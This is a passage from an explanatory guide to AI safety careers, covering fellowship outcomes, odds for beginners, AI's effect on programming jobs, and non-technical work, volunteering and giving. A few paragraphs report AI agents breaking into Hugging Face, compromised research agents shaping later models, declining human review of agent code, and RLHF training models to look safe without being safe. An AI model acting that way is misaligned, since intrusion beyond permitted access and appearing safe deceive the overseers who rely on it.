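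The programmes report their own results and seldom follow the people they turned down. When Kidd defended MATS's record, he agreed that an independent analysis by a capable team would be better. MATS could do part of that analysis itself by following the 63 people on its waiting list for summer 2026, whom mentors had ranked below the 126 with offers but above everyone else. If most of the 63 have safety posts in two years, the fellowship made less difference than the 75% suggests.

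Part of the benefit MATS gives its alumni comes at the expense of other applicants. In a 2025 survey of alumni, 32 people said the programme improved their skills, 30 said it strengthened their CV, 24 mentioned contacts and 21 mentioned a mentor's reference. MATS treats the survey as an upper bound because successful alumni were more likely to answer. Better skills can add to the total amount of good research, but a better CV mostly helps its owner get a job ahead of someone else.

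Some graduates end up in capabilities work, the research and engineering that makes AI systems more powerful. It uses largely the same skills as safety work, and ARENA says it selects partly for people likely to choose safety over general AI development. Clay estimated that about 30 of the fellows, or 4.5%, worked at frontier labs (the companies building the most powerful models) but not on teams explicitly devoted to safety. Not all of them do capabilities work. In an earlier MATS survey, three alumni who had finished the programme said they were doing capabilities work.

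On Clay's figures, about 18 people work in safety for each one in the 4.5%. The fellowships would do net harm only if one person in that 4.5% did about 18 times as much harm as a typical safety worker did good. That seems unlikely, unless much of the work counted as safety also helps companies build more powerful systems faster, as some critics of the labs believe. Nobody counts the people who learn machine learning out of concern about AI, fail to get into a programme and take an ordinary AI job. Most applicants are rejected, so this group could be larger than the 4.5%.

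### How many posts there are

In a career review that is now several years old, 80,000 Hours estimated that only about 300 people were working on technical ways to reduce existential risk from AI. In October 2026, BlueDot Impact's founder, Dewi Erwan, estimated that two to three thousand people were "working full time on trying to make AI go well". Erwan's category is broader and presumably includes policy and other non-technical staff, so comparing the two estimates does not show how fast the field has grown.

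MATS alone received about as many applications for one summer as there are people working in the whole field. BlueDot has more than 10,000 alumni and says that 25% of its graduates land "impactful roles" within six months. If that rate held for all of them, about 2,500 people would have found such roles, which is roughly the size of the field by Erwan's count. Either the rate applies only to some graduates, or "impactful" covers much more than full-time AI safety work, perhaps including biosecurity, for which BlueDot also trains people.

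The field can grow, and its funders want it to. But a newcomer has to find an organisation with the money and senior staff to take them on, and the number of applicants has been rising quickly.

### Two worked examples

If MATS makes offers to 5.7% of applicants and 75% of its fellows go on to work in the field, as published figures suggest, then roughly 4% of applicants reach safety work through MATS. Those applicants have already learned a lot, and many have research experience. An estimate for someone starting from nothing would also have to include the odds of completing the earlier steps.

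The percentages for the first three steps in the table are guesses. The chance of entering a programme is based on several applications to programmes with published acceptance rates of roughly 3% to 6%, and to an easier programme such as SPAR. An applicant who looks weak to one programme will probably look weak to the others, so five applications do not give five independent chances. The table also gives the beginner a lower chance of a post than MATS alumni have, because MATS fellows are an unusually strong group.

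| Step | Hours | Complete beginner | Experienced software engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn to program to a professional standard | 1,000 | 30% | Already done |
| Learn machine learning | 400 | 50% | 80% |
| Reproduce a paper | 300 | 50% | 80% |
| Enter a programme after several applications | 100 | 10% | 20% |
| Get a safety post | | 50% | 75% |
| Whole chain | 1,800 | 0.4% | 10% |

The beginner has about a 1 in 270 chance of ending up in a post, and the engineer's chance is roughly 26 times higher, at about 1 in 10. A beginner who completes the first three steps has a 5% chance (10% of 50%).

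Getting a post doesn't guarantee that the work reduces risk. If a post again lasts ten years and 30% of the work would not otherwise have been done, a beginner who starts these steps adds, on average, about four days of research, and an engineer about three and a half months. Rogers-Smith thinks a few people do most of the good in alignment research, and that great work in another area is probably better than mediocre work in this one.

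Of 1,000 beginners, 300 learn to program well, 150 go on to learn machine learning and 75 reproduce a paper. Between seven and eight enter a programme, and about four get posts. Even if the people who drop out of a step spend no time on it, the group spends 390,000 hours in total, or about 104,000 per post. The same calculation for 1,000 engineers gives 6,000 hours per post. The beginners spend most of their hours learning to program, which may well get them a better job, but only a handful of them will have done anything about AI risk.

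The percentages could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three at each step. A beginner with a physics degree who turns out to love programming might have an 80% chance of passing each of the first three steps, a 20% chance of entering a programme and a 75% chance of a post after that. Their overall chance is nearly 8%, close to the engineer's. An engineer with only a 6% chance of entering a programme and a 50% chance of a post after it has an overall chance of about 2%. Aptitude can matter as much as starting point, and most beginners don't know how much aptitude they have.

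The time required is a problem even for talented people. At ten hours a week, 1,800 hours take about three and a half years. Rodriguez's 18 months would allow fewer than 800 hours at that pace, which is not enough to finish learning to program.

### What a beginner can test in a month

A month of evenings and weekends, about 40 hours, is enough to find out whether the steps toward safety work are worth starting. BlueDot's free 90-minute introduction to AI safety is a good use of the first evening, because some people will find the subject less interesting than they expected.

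After that, 80,000 Hours suggests writing a small Python program that reminds you to take a break every two hours, which it says a complete beginner can do in under 20 minutes. You can spend the rest of the first two weeks on a beginner's course and then on one small program you design yourself, without step-by-step instructions. AI models can write programs like these in seconds, so you will learn about your aptitude only if you write the code yourself. 80,000 Hours looks for people who can break a problem into logical parts, form and test guesses about what went wrong, try many different solutions and pay close attention to detail. Beginners' code usually fails the first time, so you will quickly see whether that describes you.

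In the third week, a beginner can follow a tutorial to build a small neural network that recognises handwritten digits, a common first exercise in machine learning. They can then write down what they expect to happen if they change something, such as the number of layers, and make the change. This takes some maths, and is the closest a beginner can get in a few hours to the daily work of a research engineer.

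The last week is a good time to get an honest opinion. Rogers-Smith recommends asking people in the field whether you are on track and making it easy for them to say no, for example by telling them how much it would help you to move sooner to something you are better at. It helps to show them the code and say how long it took. 80,000 Hours gives free career advice, though people who already have some machine learning experience will get more out of it.

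Continuing to learn to code makes sense if you kept working after the planned hours were up, fixed most of your own errors and can see where another 1,800 hours would come from. If you don't have those hours, it probably makes sense to stop, even if the month went well. If you have the time but disliked the work, the choice is less clear, because people often enjoy a skill more once they are good at it. Another month would help you decide. An engineer who already programs for a living can instead spend the month fixing an open issue in Inspect, a free tool for testing AI models, while applying for jobs.

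## What one more programmer changes now that AI writes code

A beginner who has the aptitude and can study ten hours a week would finish their 1,800 hours in mid-2030 and join a safety team as a junior engineer. Andy Jones appealed for engineers in 2021 because safety teams were short of people who could write their software. AI models now write most of the new code at several leading AI companies, so a new programmer may add much less than Jones expected.

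### How much AI has sped up programming

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling the pull requests each engineer completed per month. The company paid for unlimited use of AI coding tools. By April 2026 the average active developer was producing 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90% of them as AI-written.

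Other things changed at the company, so He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. Two stricter methods gave average gains of only 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the usual 5% level, though these methods probably understate an effect that grows with months of use. The company was unusually keen on AI, so gains at other firms would probably be smaller.

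The gains were similar for junior and senior engineers. But earlier randomised trials by Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) found larger gains for less experienced developers. Among the 4,867 developers in those trials, those with an AI tool that suggested code as they typed completed 26% more tasks. At the company in He's study, managers gained the most, about 86%, probably because AI let people who had written little code start contributing. That makes being able to program less of an advantage on its own.

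The extra code also doubled the load on each human reviewer, because total pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and wrote comments on 21%, down from about 39%. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes, which suggests that quality did not collapse. But a security hole can sit in a program for years before anyone undoes the change that caused it.

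In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. With all the current tools, developers produced 17 times as many lines of code and 2.8 times as many commits (saved sets of changes), but only 1.3 times as many releases (finished versions for people to use). New apps multiplied on several app stores, but their total use did not rise. The data leave out most software that companies build for themselves, where the pattern could differ.

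Demirer and colleagues explain the gap with a bottleneck. Software needs both code and human work such as reviewing and deciding what to release, and plenty of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero would mean that neither can replace the other at all. A simplified, single-stage version of their model shows what this implies:

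*Output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human work⁻³)^(−1/3)*

The model's two inputs, code and the remaining human work, both start at 1, so output starts at 1. Their equal weights are an assumption. Doubling the code raises output by 21%, and unlimited code raises it by only 26%. Before AI, 10% more code would have added about 4.5% to output. Once code is unlimited, 10% more code adds nothing, while 10% more human work adds 10%. In this model, the marginal effect of someone who only writes code falls to almost zero, and that of someone who does the remaining human work roughly doubles.

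### What AI companies still need people for

Google's chief executive said in April that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 25% in 2024, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026). But in a later count by Google DeepMind, its AI research arm, agents completed 11.9% of pull requests entirely on their own in September, up from 7.5% in April. The rest still needed a person to contribute, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026). People still chose research directions, designed experiments and worked out why training runs went wrong.

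The figures come from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which concluded in October that AI had not significantly accelerated the company's research from end to end. That conclusion drew on a survey of 12 senior staff, so it is partly a matter of opinion. Six weeks later the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's progress (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026).

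For a beginner, the trend in the share of changes that agents complete alone matters more than its current level. If the share keeps rising by about 0.9 percentage points a month, it will reach about half by mid-2030. If it instead keeps growing by the same percentage each month, it will reach 100% in the second half of 2028, before our beginner has finished studying. Two data points aren't enough to tell which path is likelier.

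### Fewer jobs for beginners

Junior programmers have traditionally learned on the job, and employers seem to be hiring fewer of them. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used American payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, and sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks AI could do. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Most of the gap among young workers came from reduced hiring, and layoffs played a small part.

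EIG, an American economic think tank, argued in *Looking for the Ladder* that an earlier version of this finding reflected the sharp rise in interest rates after 2022. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening long after rates peaked, and that it remains when they leave out technology firms and computing jobs. They concede that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that some of it began before ChatGPT, and that national surveys show a smaller one. They don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap.

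*No Widespread Displacement* (2026), a summary of the research, distinguishes codified knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks, from tacit knowledge, which comes from practice and mentoring. Beginners who take an online Python course learn almost entirely codified knowledge. Employment has fallen among young workers in jobs that depend on codified knowledge and risen among experienced workers in jobs that depend on tacit knowledge.

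### What this means for safety teams

None of these studies covered safety organisations, which are small and may behave differently. But much of a junior safety engineer's work consists of tasks with a clear right answer, such as running standard tests on a new model, cleaning data, speeding up slow code or reproducing a published result. AI agents do well on tasks like these because they can try, check the result and try again. Published replications will probably also count for less in job applications, since employers can't easily tell how much of the work the applicant did.

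AI agents are also moving into the research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes agents that worked on ten known ways models misbehave. The 28 people in the human comparison group were far beyond entry level, as each had at least a year of technical safety experience and a paper on the failure in question. The paper limits its claims to problems that public benchmarks or automated auditing tools can score, and warns that the results may not carry over to open-ended research.

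People are most needed for the open-ended part of the work. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated safety research could convince people that a dangerously misaligned AI is safe, even if no agent is trying to deceive them. Agents have the same weights, training and data, so they tend to make the same mistakes. A hundred of their studies that agree may therefore be little more evidence than one, and somebody has to notice the assumption they all share.

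Yet people are already checking code less. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) measured code review on GitHub across 224 organisations that develop AI. About 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI had a formal review by someone other than the author. For developers who run fleets of agents, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. The comparison covers only public code, and private code at the same organisations may get more review.

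Choosing what to research is also still a human job. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper from the research institute RAND, note that no AI system whose workings are public sets its own research agenda. They also warn that research agents inside AI companies have the same access to code and models as trusted employees, so someone who compromised one could subtly influence the next generation of AI. Companies therefore need people who can limit what agents can access and spot the ones that misbehave, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face in July.

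These skills take beginners longer to learn than programming does. A good reviewer has usually written, broken and repaired a lot of code. If employers stop paying juniors to do that, new reviewers will have to learn some other way. One option is to aim for work with slow or ambiguous feedback. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) recommends this because people are hardest to replace with AI where nobody can quickly measure whether the work is good.

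Even these jobs may not last. The same iXBT article cites interviews with staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind who expect fully fledged recursive self-improvement to begin in three to twelve months. IFP, a Washington think tank, examined similar claims in 2026 and found empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but much less certainty about how much this would speed up AI. If the insiders are right, a plan that produces results in 2030 is too late for research of any kind. If self-improvement begins five years later than they expect, experienced checkers will be very valuable, and today's students could be among them.

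### Could more safety workers make AI more dangerous?

Some people worried about AI think training newcomers in machine learning does harm. One reason is that some graduates of safety courses go on to capabilities work. The other is that research on making models do what users want also makes them better products, which attract customers, investment and competitors.

The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Christiano, Leike and colleagues developed it at OpenAI and DeepMind in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), partly for safety reasons. It is hard to write down a rule for good behaviour, but people can often recognise it when they see it. The method has three steps:

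1. The AI produces two responses to the same request, and a person picks the better one. People do this many thousands of times.
2. A second model learns to give each response a score that predicts these choices. If responses A and B have scores *a* and *b*, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ).
3. The AI then trains to produce responses with high scores.

In 2022, OpenAI's *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang et al.) showed that people preferred the answers of a model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to those of the original GPT-3, even though the new model had only 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and GPT-3 had 175 billion. For the paper's largest model, the RLHF stage used less than 2% of the computing that had gone into training GPT-3. OpenAI used a similar method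 for ChatGPT, released that November, and companies and investors then put large sums into AI. Critics conclude that safety researchers supplied a missing piece of the product that started the AI race.

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), Paul Christiano defended research on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). He argued that simpler methods, such as training a model to imitate good answers, worked nearly as well, so companies would have had usable chatbots soon anyway. He also argued that holding RLHF back would have left people underestimating what existing models could do and made the eventual jump more abrupt. He added that researchers needed a basic method that worked before they could study harder problems, such as supervising an AI on tasks that people cannot judge.

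The first reply has the usual weakness of replaceability arguments, which is that "soon anyway" might mean six months, a long time to people who think they have 18 months. The point about abrupt jumps depends on whether anyone would have used the quieter period well. Supporters can add that ChatGPT alerted the public and politicians to AI, and that campaigns for a pause would otherwise have had a much smaller audience. Opponents can answer that RLHF rewards what raters approve of, so a model can learn to look safe without being safe. Nobody can test what would have happened in 2022 without RLHF, so the dispute depends on how much the extra time matters.

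Suppose each extra year before dangerous AI arrives lowers the chance of catastrophe by 2 percentage points, because governments and researchers use the time. A safety project that brings dangerous AI forward by a week then raises the risk by about 0.04 points, and is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk by more than that in some other way. If an extra year lowers the risk by just 0.2 points, the project needs to achieve only a tenth as much. Supporters of a pause usually think extra time matters a lot, so they are much more suspicious of work like RLHF.

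One new programmer probably does little to speed up AI capabilities, and AI coding has made that effect smaller. If writing code no longer limits AI companies, an extra programmer who ends up in an ordinary AI job adds less to capabilities than they would have in 2021. A safety researcher who invents a reliable automatic checker could speed up capabilities more, because human review is one of the main things slowing the companies down. The checker may still be worth having, since the companies are already going ahead with less review. People who work on it should ask who will get it first, and whether it will replace human judgement or support it.

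### Does programming help people judge claims about AI?

A more modest case for learning to code is that citizens who understand computers will be harder to fool about AI. There is some evidence that programming improves other skills. *The Cognitive Benefits of Learning Computer Programming* (Scherer, Siddiq and Sánchez Viveros, 2019) combined 105 studies and found an average gain of about half a standard deviation on tests of other abilities. Learners improved in mathematics and creative thinking, and improved least in literacy and general school achievement. Those tests didn't measure anything close to judging a politician's statement about superintelligence, and no study seems to have tested whether learning to program makes adults better at that.

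Knowing more about AI does seem to change attitudes. In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) found that people who knew less about AI were more eager to use it, partly because it seemed magical to them. But someone can learn how AI works without writing a program, and experts still disagree about the biggest questions. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Between 38% and 51% of them, depending on the question's wording, put at least a 10% chance on an outcome as bad as extinction, while the others, who had similar technical training, thought it less likely.

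A first programming course can even mislead students into thinking that a company can simply correct a dangerous AI model's code. In an ordinary program, a person writes each rule, and someone who dislikes what the program does can find the responsible line and change it. A modern AI model is instead made by training, which adjusts billions of numbers until the output is good, and researchers understand only a little of what those numbers mean. Students can see the difference in an afternoon by building the small digit recogniser from the one-month test and opening the finished network, which contains only numbers.

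Judging most public claims about AI means asking what was counted, which is a different skill from programming. For example, AI is said to write 75% of Google's code, while 88% of changes at Google DeepMind still need a person. The first figure is a share of code and the second is a share of finished changes, and a change can need a person even if AI wrote every line. The 75% figure therefore need not mean that programmers have almost nothing left to do, or that Google is exaggerating. Anyone who compares election polls can learn to check what a figure counts. Spending a few evenings testing an AI model on a subject you know well, and noting where it is confidently wrong, will probably teach you more about its reliability than spending them on Python.

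### Who should still learn

The best candidates are people who already check things for a living, such as statisticians, accountants who audit large firms and network administrators. They know how errors go unnoticed, and AI can now write the code for them. They need to learn enough to read that code, test it on cases with known answers and recognize when a result is too good to be true. That might take a couple of hundred hours, far fewer than the 1,800 a beginner needs, and it would help them at work even if they never joined a safety team. Network administrators have the shortest route to helping, since they can learn to restrict and monitor AI agents at their own employer.

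Students with several years ahead of them can still reasonably study programming if they enjoy it, preferably alongside statistics or security. They should write some programs without AI's help, because people who have never found bugs in their own code will struggle to find them in code written by AI. Given the figures for young workers, they shouldn't count on an entry-level coding job to finish their training.

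Programming is rarely the best way to help with AI risk in one's spare time. A volunteer who needs to sort 2,000 supporters by electoral district can ask an AI model for a script, check 20 of the results by hand, and spend the rest of the evening phoning people.

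## Working, volunteering or giving money without technical skills

People who don't program can still work for a safety organisation, volunteer at one, or donate to it. In 80,000 Hours' *AI safety needs more than engineers*, a writer named Avital recalls assuming that the field needed only technical talent and money, and going to graduate school for medieval history instead. Avital later saw that research organisations also have to hire people, run events, raise money and explain their work to outsiders. Some former technical staff had moved into these jobs because they thought them "genuinely more needed right now".

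### What the jobs involve

The jobs overlap, and in an organisation of ten people one employee may do several of them.

| Work | What the person does | Experience that transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | Sets up hiring, pay, budgets and offices; a chief operating officer also helps decide strategy | Running a growing business or charity |
| Events and programmes | Plans workshops and fellowships, finds mentors, tracks what participants do afterwards | Conference planning, project management |
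| Recruiting | Seeks out candidates, designs work tests, runs hiring rounds | Headhunting, human resources |
| Communications | Writes for the public, answers the press, makes videos | Journalism, public relations |
| Policy | Drafts proposals and briefs officials | Government, political campaigns |
| Law | Handles contracts, drafts rules, brings cases | Legal practice, often with policy work |
| Fundraising | Finds donors and reports to them on how the organisation spent their money | Charity fundraising, sales |

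A chief of staff takes work off a chief executive. One interviewed for 80,000 Hours' *Scaling organisations making AI go well* said that running a hiring round and drafting public statements mattered because it freed the chief executive to make urgent decisions. Research managers plan projects, set goals and help researchers who get stuck. According to 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026), project managers and executive coaches can do this well without being great researchers. It adds that someone who has managed a team of 30 or more could make a big difference at a leading safety organisation, even with little direct experience of AI.

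*What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026) counts how often employers want different skills. It covers three years of safety and security jobs on the 80,000 Hours job board, where one posting can have several skill labels. Research appears on 43% of postings, policy on 24%, operations on 15% to 19%, and outreach on 7%. Only 44 postings listed legal skills and 43 listed finance. Among 349 leadership jobs, 52% listed management skills and under 9% listed research.

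### Are these roles scarcer than research posts?

The best evidence that people without technical skills are needed is about senior jobs. 80,000 Hours reports two surveys, one of its own and one by a grantmaker, in which safety organisations struggled most to fill senior management and operations roles. Its *Building the field of AI safety* gives an example from a less senior job. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, drew thousands of applications for one round of its fellowship, but heard from only a few qualified people when it advertised for someone to help run it. Kairos and Constellation, which train people for the field, estimate that it will produce about 2,000 research fellows in 2026 and about 300 fellows of other kinds.

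*New talent is coming to AI safety what happens next* draws on 25 interviews, 18 with professionals trying to enter the field and seven with leaders and recruiters. One organisation had received 670 applications for a single special-projects job. A hiring manager routinely found at least 20 candidates per round who immediately looked qualified. If that is common, some vacancies stay open because employers are slow or afraid to choose.

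Pay also gives some reason for doubt. The median technical job in the field pays more than the median job in fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people for AI safety and building the organisations they need). Employers usually pay more for scarce skills, although competition from AI companies would keep technical pay high in any case. 80,000 Hours also has an interest in the question, since it is a fieldbuilding organisation and runs a job board and a headhunting service.

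Managers who have run large teams and also understand AI safety are probably scarcer than junior researchers. Avital's article is much less useful to a recent graduate who writes well and likes people, because hundreds of others fit that description and some already know the hiring manager.

### Finding an opening and getting hired

Most people begin with the 80,000 Hours job board or AISafety.com's *Jobs* page. In spring 2026 the *Jobs* page listed a programme coordinator post at Constellation for people with one to four years' experience, and a remote executive operations post at FAR AI, a research organisation, for people with five to nine. In August the legal and security publisher Lawfare also advertised for a *Program Assistant, Artificial Intelligence* (McBrien, 2026). Fellowships open for short periods once or twice a year, so cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026)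 recommends filling in their expression-of-interest forms when applications are closed.

Many jobs go to people already known to somebody in the field. The advertisement for *AI Safety Needs Generalists*, a 2026 panel discussion, describes the route into the field as "largely informal" and dependent on referrals. One of its panellists, Joping Chai, worked in consulting, online retail and Singapore's public service before becoming people and operations manager at Apollo Research, a London safety organisation. Headhunters can help, but they place few people. The 80,000 Hours headhunting service searches a database of more than 16,000 candidates and has helped place just over 40 since 2025, or about one in 400 (De Santis, 2026, *80,000 Hours is hiring for 6 roles*).

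Employers often turn down experienced applicants for lacking "context", meaning knowledge of AI safety and of the organisation's priorities. They have some reason to, since an operations chief may have to decide which donors to approach, or how to budget when the staff expect AI to change everything within two years. Narrowly defined work, such as setting up payroll or IT systems, requires less context, so those jobs are a good first target for outsiders.

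Employers also misjudge people. Reading 670 applications takes 56 hours at five minutes each, or under six hours at the 30 seconds each that one interviewee reported. At that speed, it is easy to skip someone with an unfamiliar career. A commenter with more than 20 years in public health wrote on *New talent is coming to AI safety what happens next* that several people had told them former government employees were too rigid for the field. One senior candidate went through eight stages in eight months, including two work tests totalling eight hours, for a job managing a small team.

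A rough estimate can help people decide whether to apply. If an experienced manager spends 100 hours learning about AI safety and 200 hours on 20 applications, each with a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one offer is about 18%. That is about 1,650 hours per post, compared with the 6,000 estimated earlier for experienced engineers who retrain. For someone with no relevant experience and a 1 in 670 chance per application, the chance of an offer falls to 3% and the time per post rises to about 10,000 hours. Both estimates are too optimistic because they treat applications as independent, whereas employers tend to reject the same person for the same reasons.

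Avital suggests preparing by following developments in AI, rewriting your CV around relevant experience, collecting testimonials and publishing a few posts. When 80,000 Hours asked 38 leaders of safety organisations how people could prepare, they mentioned BlueDot's courses most often (*Survey results*, 2025). It is a mistake to let an AI model tailor your CV too closely. One recruiter described applicants who, on a call, could not discuss the experience listed on their CVs.

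Most rejections come without useful feedback, so applicants have to work out what went wrong. Ten applications without an interview suggest a problem with the CV or with context, and someone in the field can usually tell which in a short call. Repeated failures at work tests suggest a problem with the work itself. Before they start, people should decide how many hours and how much of their savings they are willing to use. Rodriguez reports that people who seek advice about switching drop out reasonably often once they see how much effort it takes, and at least three of the professionals interviewed had already given up stable, well-paid jobs.

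A communications job at an AI company can turn out to be public relations if employees may publish only good news. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI advertised for people to explain its safety work, according to Marketing Brew's *AI brands are hiring to reshape narratives around safety*. One listing asked for someone to convey "the uncertainties that remain". To check whether a team does this, candidates can ask for an example of a bad safety result that it made public, and who approved it.

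### When volunteering helps

Unpaid help is useful when it saves more staff time than it takes to brief, supervise and correct the volunteers. AISafety.com, a directory of resources for people interested in the field, has 1.25 salaried employees and many volunteers, according to its *About us* page. That is about 50 hours of staff time a week. If 20 volunteers each need an hour of staff time a week, they take up 40% of it, and each must save the staff more than an hour a week to be useful.

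Checking 300 links and event dates saves staff far more time than it takes to supervise. They can explain the task in 20 minutes, check a sample in another 20 and save five hours. Working on the registration desk at a conference also saves staff time overall. So does an accountant preparing a small charity's yearly accounts, because the accountant needs little supervision. People who already know the field can teach an existing course. 80,000 Hours notes that BlueDot and SPAR sometimes look for facilitators or mentors, and that asking does no harm when they aren't advertising.

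A first policy briefing usually fails the test. If a specialist could write it in three hours but needs four to correct a volunteer's draft, the organisation loses an hour, on top of the time the volunteer spent writing. A volunteer who builds a database and leaves six weeks later may use up far more staff time. Tasks that AI now does cheaply also fail, however carefully people do them. AISafety.com's *Volunteer projects* page still lists a service for transcribing conversations between alignment researchers, but it is marked as paused.

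One of the experienced professionals in the interviews offered to work for free and still met high barriers. Those barriers may be reasonable, since a volunteer in operations could see salaries and private applications, and small teams have little time to vet people. Campaign groups are keener to take volunteers. Vael Gates, who founded one called Humans in Control, appealed for volunteers on behalf of other such groups in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (Gates, 2026).

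People whose help has become a burden will often notice that staff still check all their work after a month, that replies take longer than the tasks, or that nobody can name a person who uses the result. Telling staff this and leaving is kinder than gradually stopping work halfway through a task.

### Recruiters who recruit recruiters

The 2017 forum author feared that people without an obvious role would all become community builders, creating a chain of people recruiting one another. The danger depends on what the recruits do. If every recruiter brings in ten people, and one in 20 of those becomes a recruiter while the others do something useful, the first recruiter eventually adds 19 useful people on average. If all ten become recruiters, the chain can reach thousands of people without anyone doing safety research or writing to a legislator.

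Kairos runs a fellowship for organisers of university AI safety groups. Most participants have gone on to pursue research, even though their experience suits them to fieldbuilding. 80,000 Hours argues that this leaves good fieldbuilding work undone. By its count, seven staff at BlueDot had taught more than 7,000 people, nearly 1,000 of whom now work full time on AI safety. If the courses made each of those now in the field only about 10% more likely to join it, BlueDot would deserve credit for nearly 100 careers.

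The 10% is an assumption, and at 1% the credit falls to ten careers, or between one and two per member of staff. Some of those people will also have taken posts that other capable applicants would have filled. A survey by Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety work, provides better evidence. Over 60% of several hundred people in the field named a specific fieldbuilding project as one of the most important influences on their choice of work. But Coefficient Giving funds such projects, and the survey could not reach people who had been put off by a bad introduction to the field. 80,000 Hours thinks those people are rare but admits that they are hard to survey.

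The old worry that recruits only go on to recruit others applies better to spare-time groups. A local group can spend a year holding introductory talks for newcomers, who then help to organise more introductory talks. It can avoid this by asking people to do something specific, such as reading a bill and calling an office about it, and counting a month later how many did. If the count is nearly always zero, or if the newest members are mainly planning events for newer ones, the group has this problem.

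### Where a small gift makes a difference

Large funders already pay for much of the research. Resolution, a new research organisation, raised $160 million from Coefficient Giving in its first couple of months, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*. A $500 gift would add one part in 320,000 to that. Less money goes to getting research used. *AI safety landscape and strategic gaps* gives a quick estimate that work such as turning technical ideas into enforceable standards gets less than 10% of what research gets. Gates thinks grassroots campaigning is arguably the most underfunded area, given its urgency. Most of the accounts of individual groups in Gates's post come from the groups themselves, and nobody has independently checked them.

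A large funder may turn a group down because the group is weak, or because the funder cannot be seen to support confrontational or partisan work. Small donors are most useful to good groups rejected for the second reason. A donor can ask whether the group has applied for a large grant, what the funder said, and what the next $10,000 would pay for. American donors should also check the group's tax status. Gifts to a 501(c)(3) charity are generally tax-deductible, while gifts to a 501(c)(4) group usually are not, though a 501(c)(4) can lobby much more freely.

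The choice between research, policy and campaigns also depends on how soon the donor expects a crisis. Someone who expects one decades from now has good reason to pay for research or for training researchers, but someone who expects one in 18 months should probably choose policy or campaign groups, because a new research project may take that long to produce any results. AISafety.com's *Donation guide*, last updated in June 2025, suggests that people with up to $1,000 and less than an hour to spend give to a fund such as the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, where experienced grantmakers choose the projects. The grantmakers may know of better options than the donor could find, but the donor has little say over whether research or campaigning gets the money.

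The guide also suggests a donor lottery. If 200 people each put in $500, one of them wins and decides where the whole $100,000 goes. Each has a 1 in 200 chance of winning, so on average each still directs $500. The winner has good reason to spend 50 hours on research, while 200 separate donors spending ten hours each would use 2,000 hours. The lottery depends on the winner doing that research, and it suits people who don't mind that they will probably never choose a recipient.

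Few organisations publish enough to show what a $500 donation would pay for. AISafety.com costs about $100,000 a year, which covers one full-time salary, one part-time salary and expenses such as web hosting. A $500 donation would therefore fund it for a little under two days. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker, already pays the full cost, so a donor may want to ask what extra money would add.

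Policy work costs more. *Giving Tuesday* (Zvi, 2026) includes accounts from Balsa Research, a small group that campaigns to reform American shipping law and whose staff do similar work to those of an AI policy group. A full-time economic analyst would cost Balsa about $150,000 a year, so $500 pays for just over a day. A part-time editor costs about $40,000, so $500 pays for four or five days of the contract. Balsa also spent around $60,000, the equivalent of 120 gifts of $500, on two teams of academics who have produced no meaningful results so far. Its willingness to publish this is a good sign for donors, who have more reason to doubt a group that describes every month as an emergency but cannot say what last year's donations achieved.

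Many donors also want to support a cause they feel loyal to. *A case for donating to AI risk reduction*, a post by a grantmaker, suggests working out how large a gift would satisfy that loyalty and giving the rest to AI work. A commenter on the post thought individuals should probably focus on one thing. That makes sense for the AI portion, because a few hundred dollars barely changes an organisation's need for more money, so the best choice for the first $100 is usually also the best choice for the fifth $100.

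### Acting within an ordinary job

Lawyers, teachers and insurers are unlikely to find a safety post that uses their training, but they may have some influence where they are.

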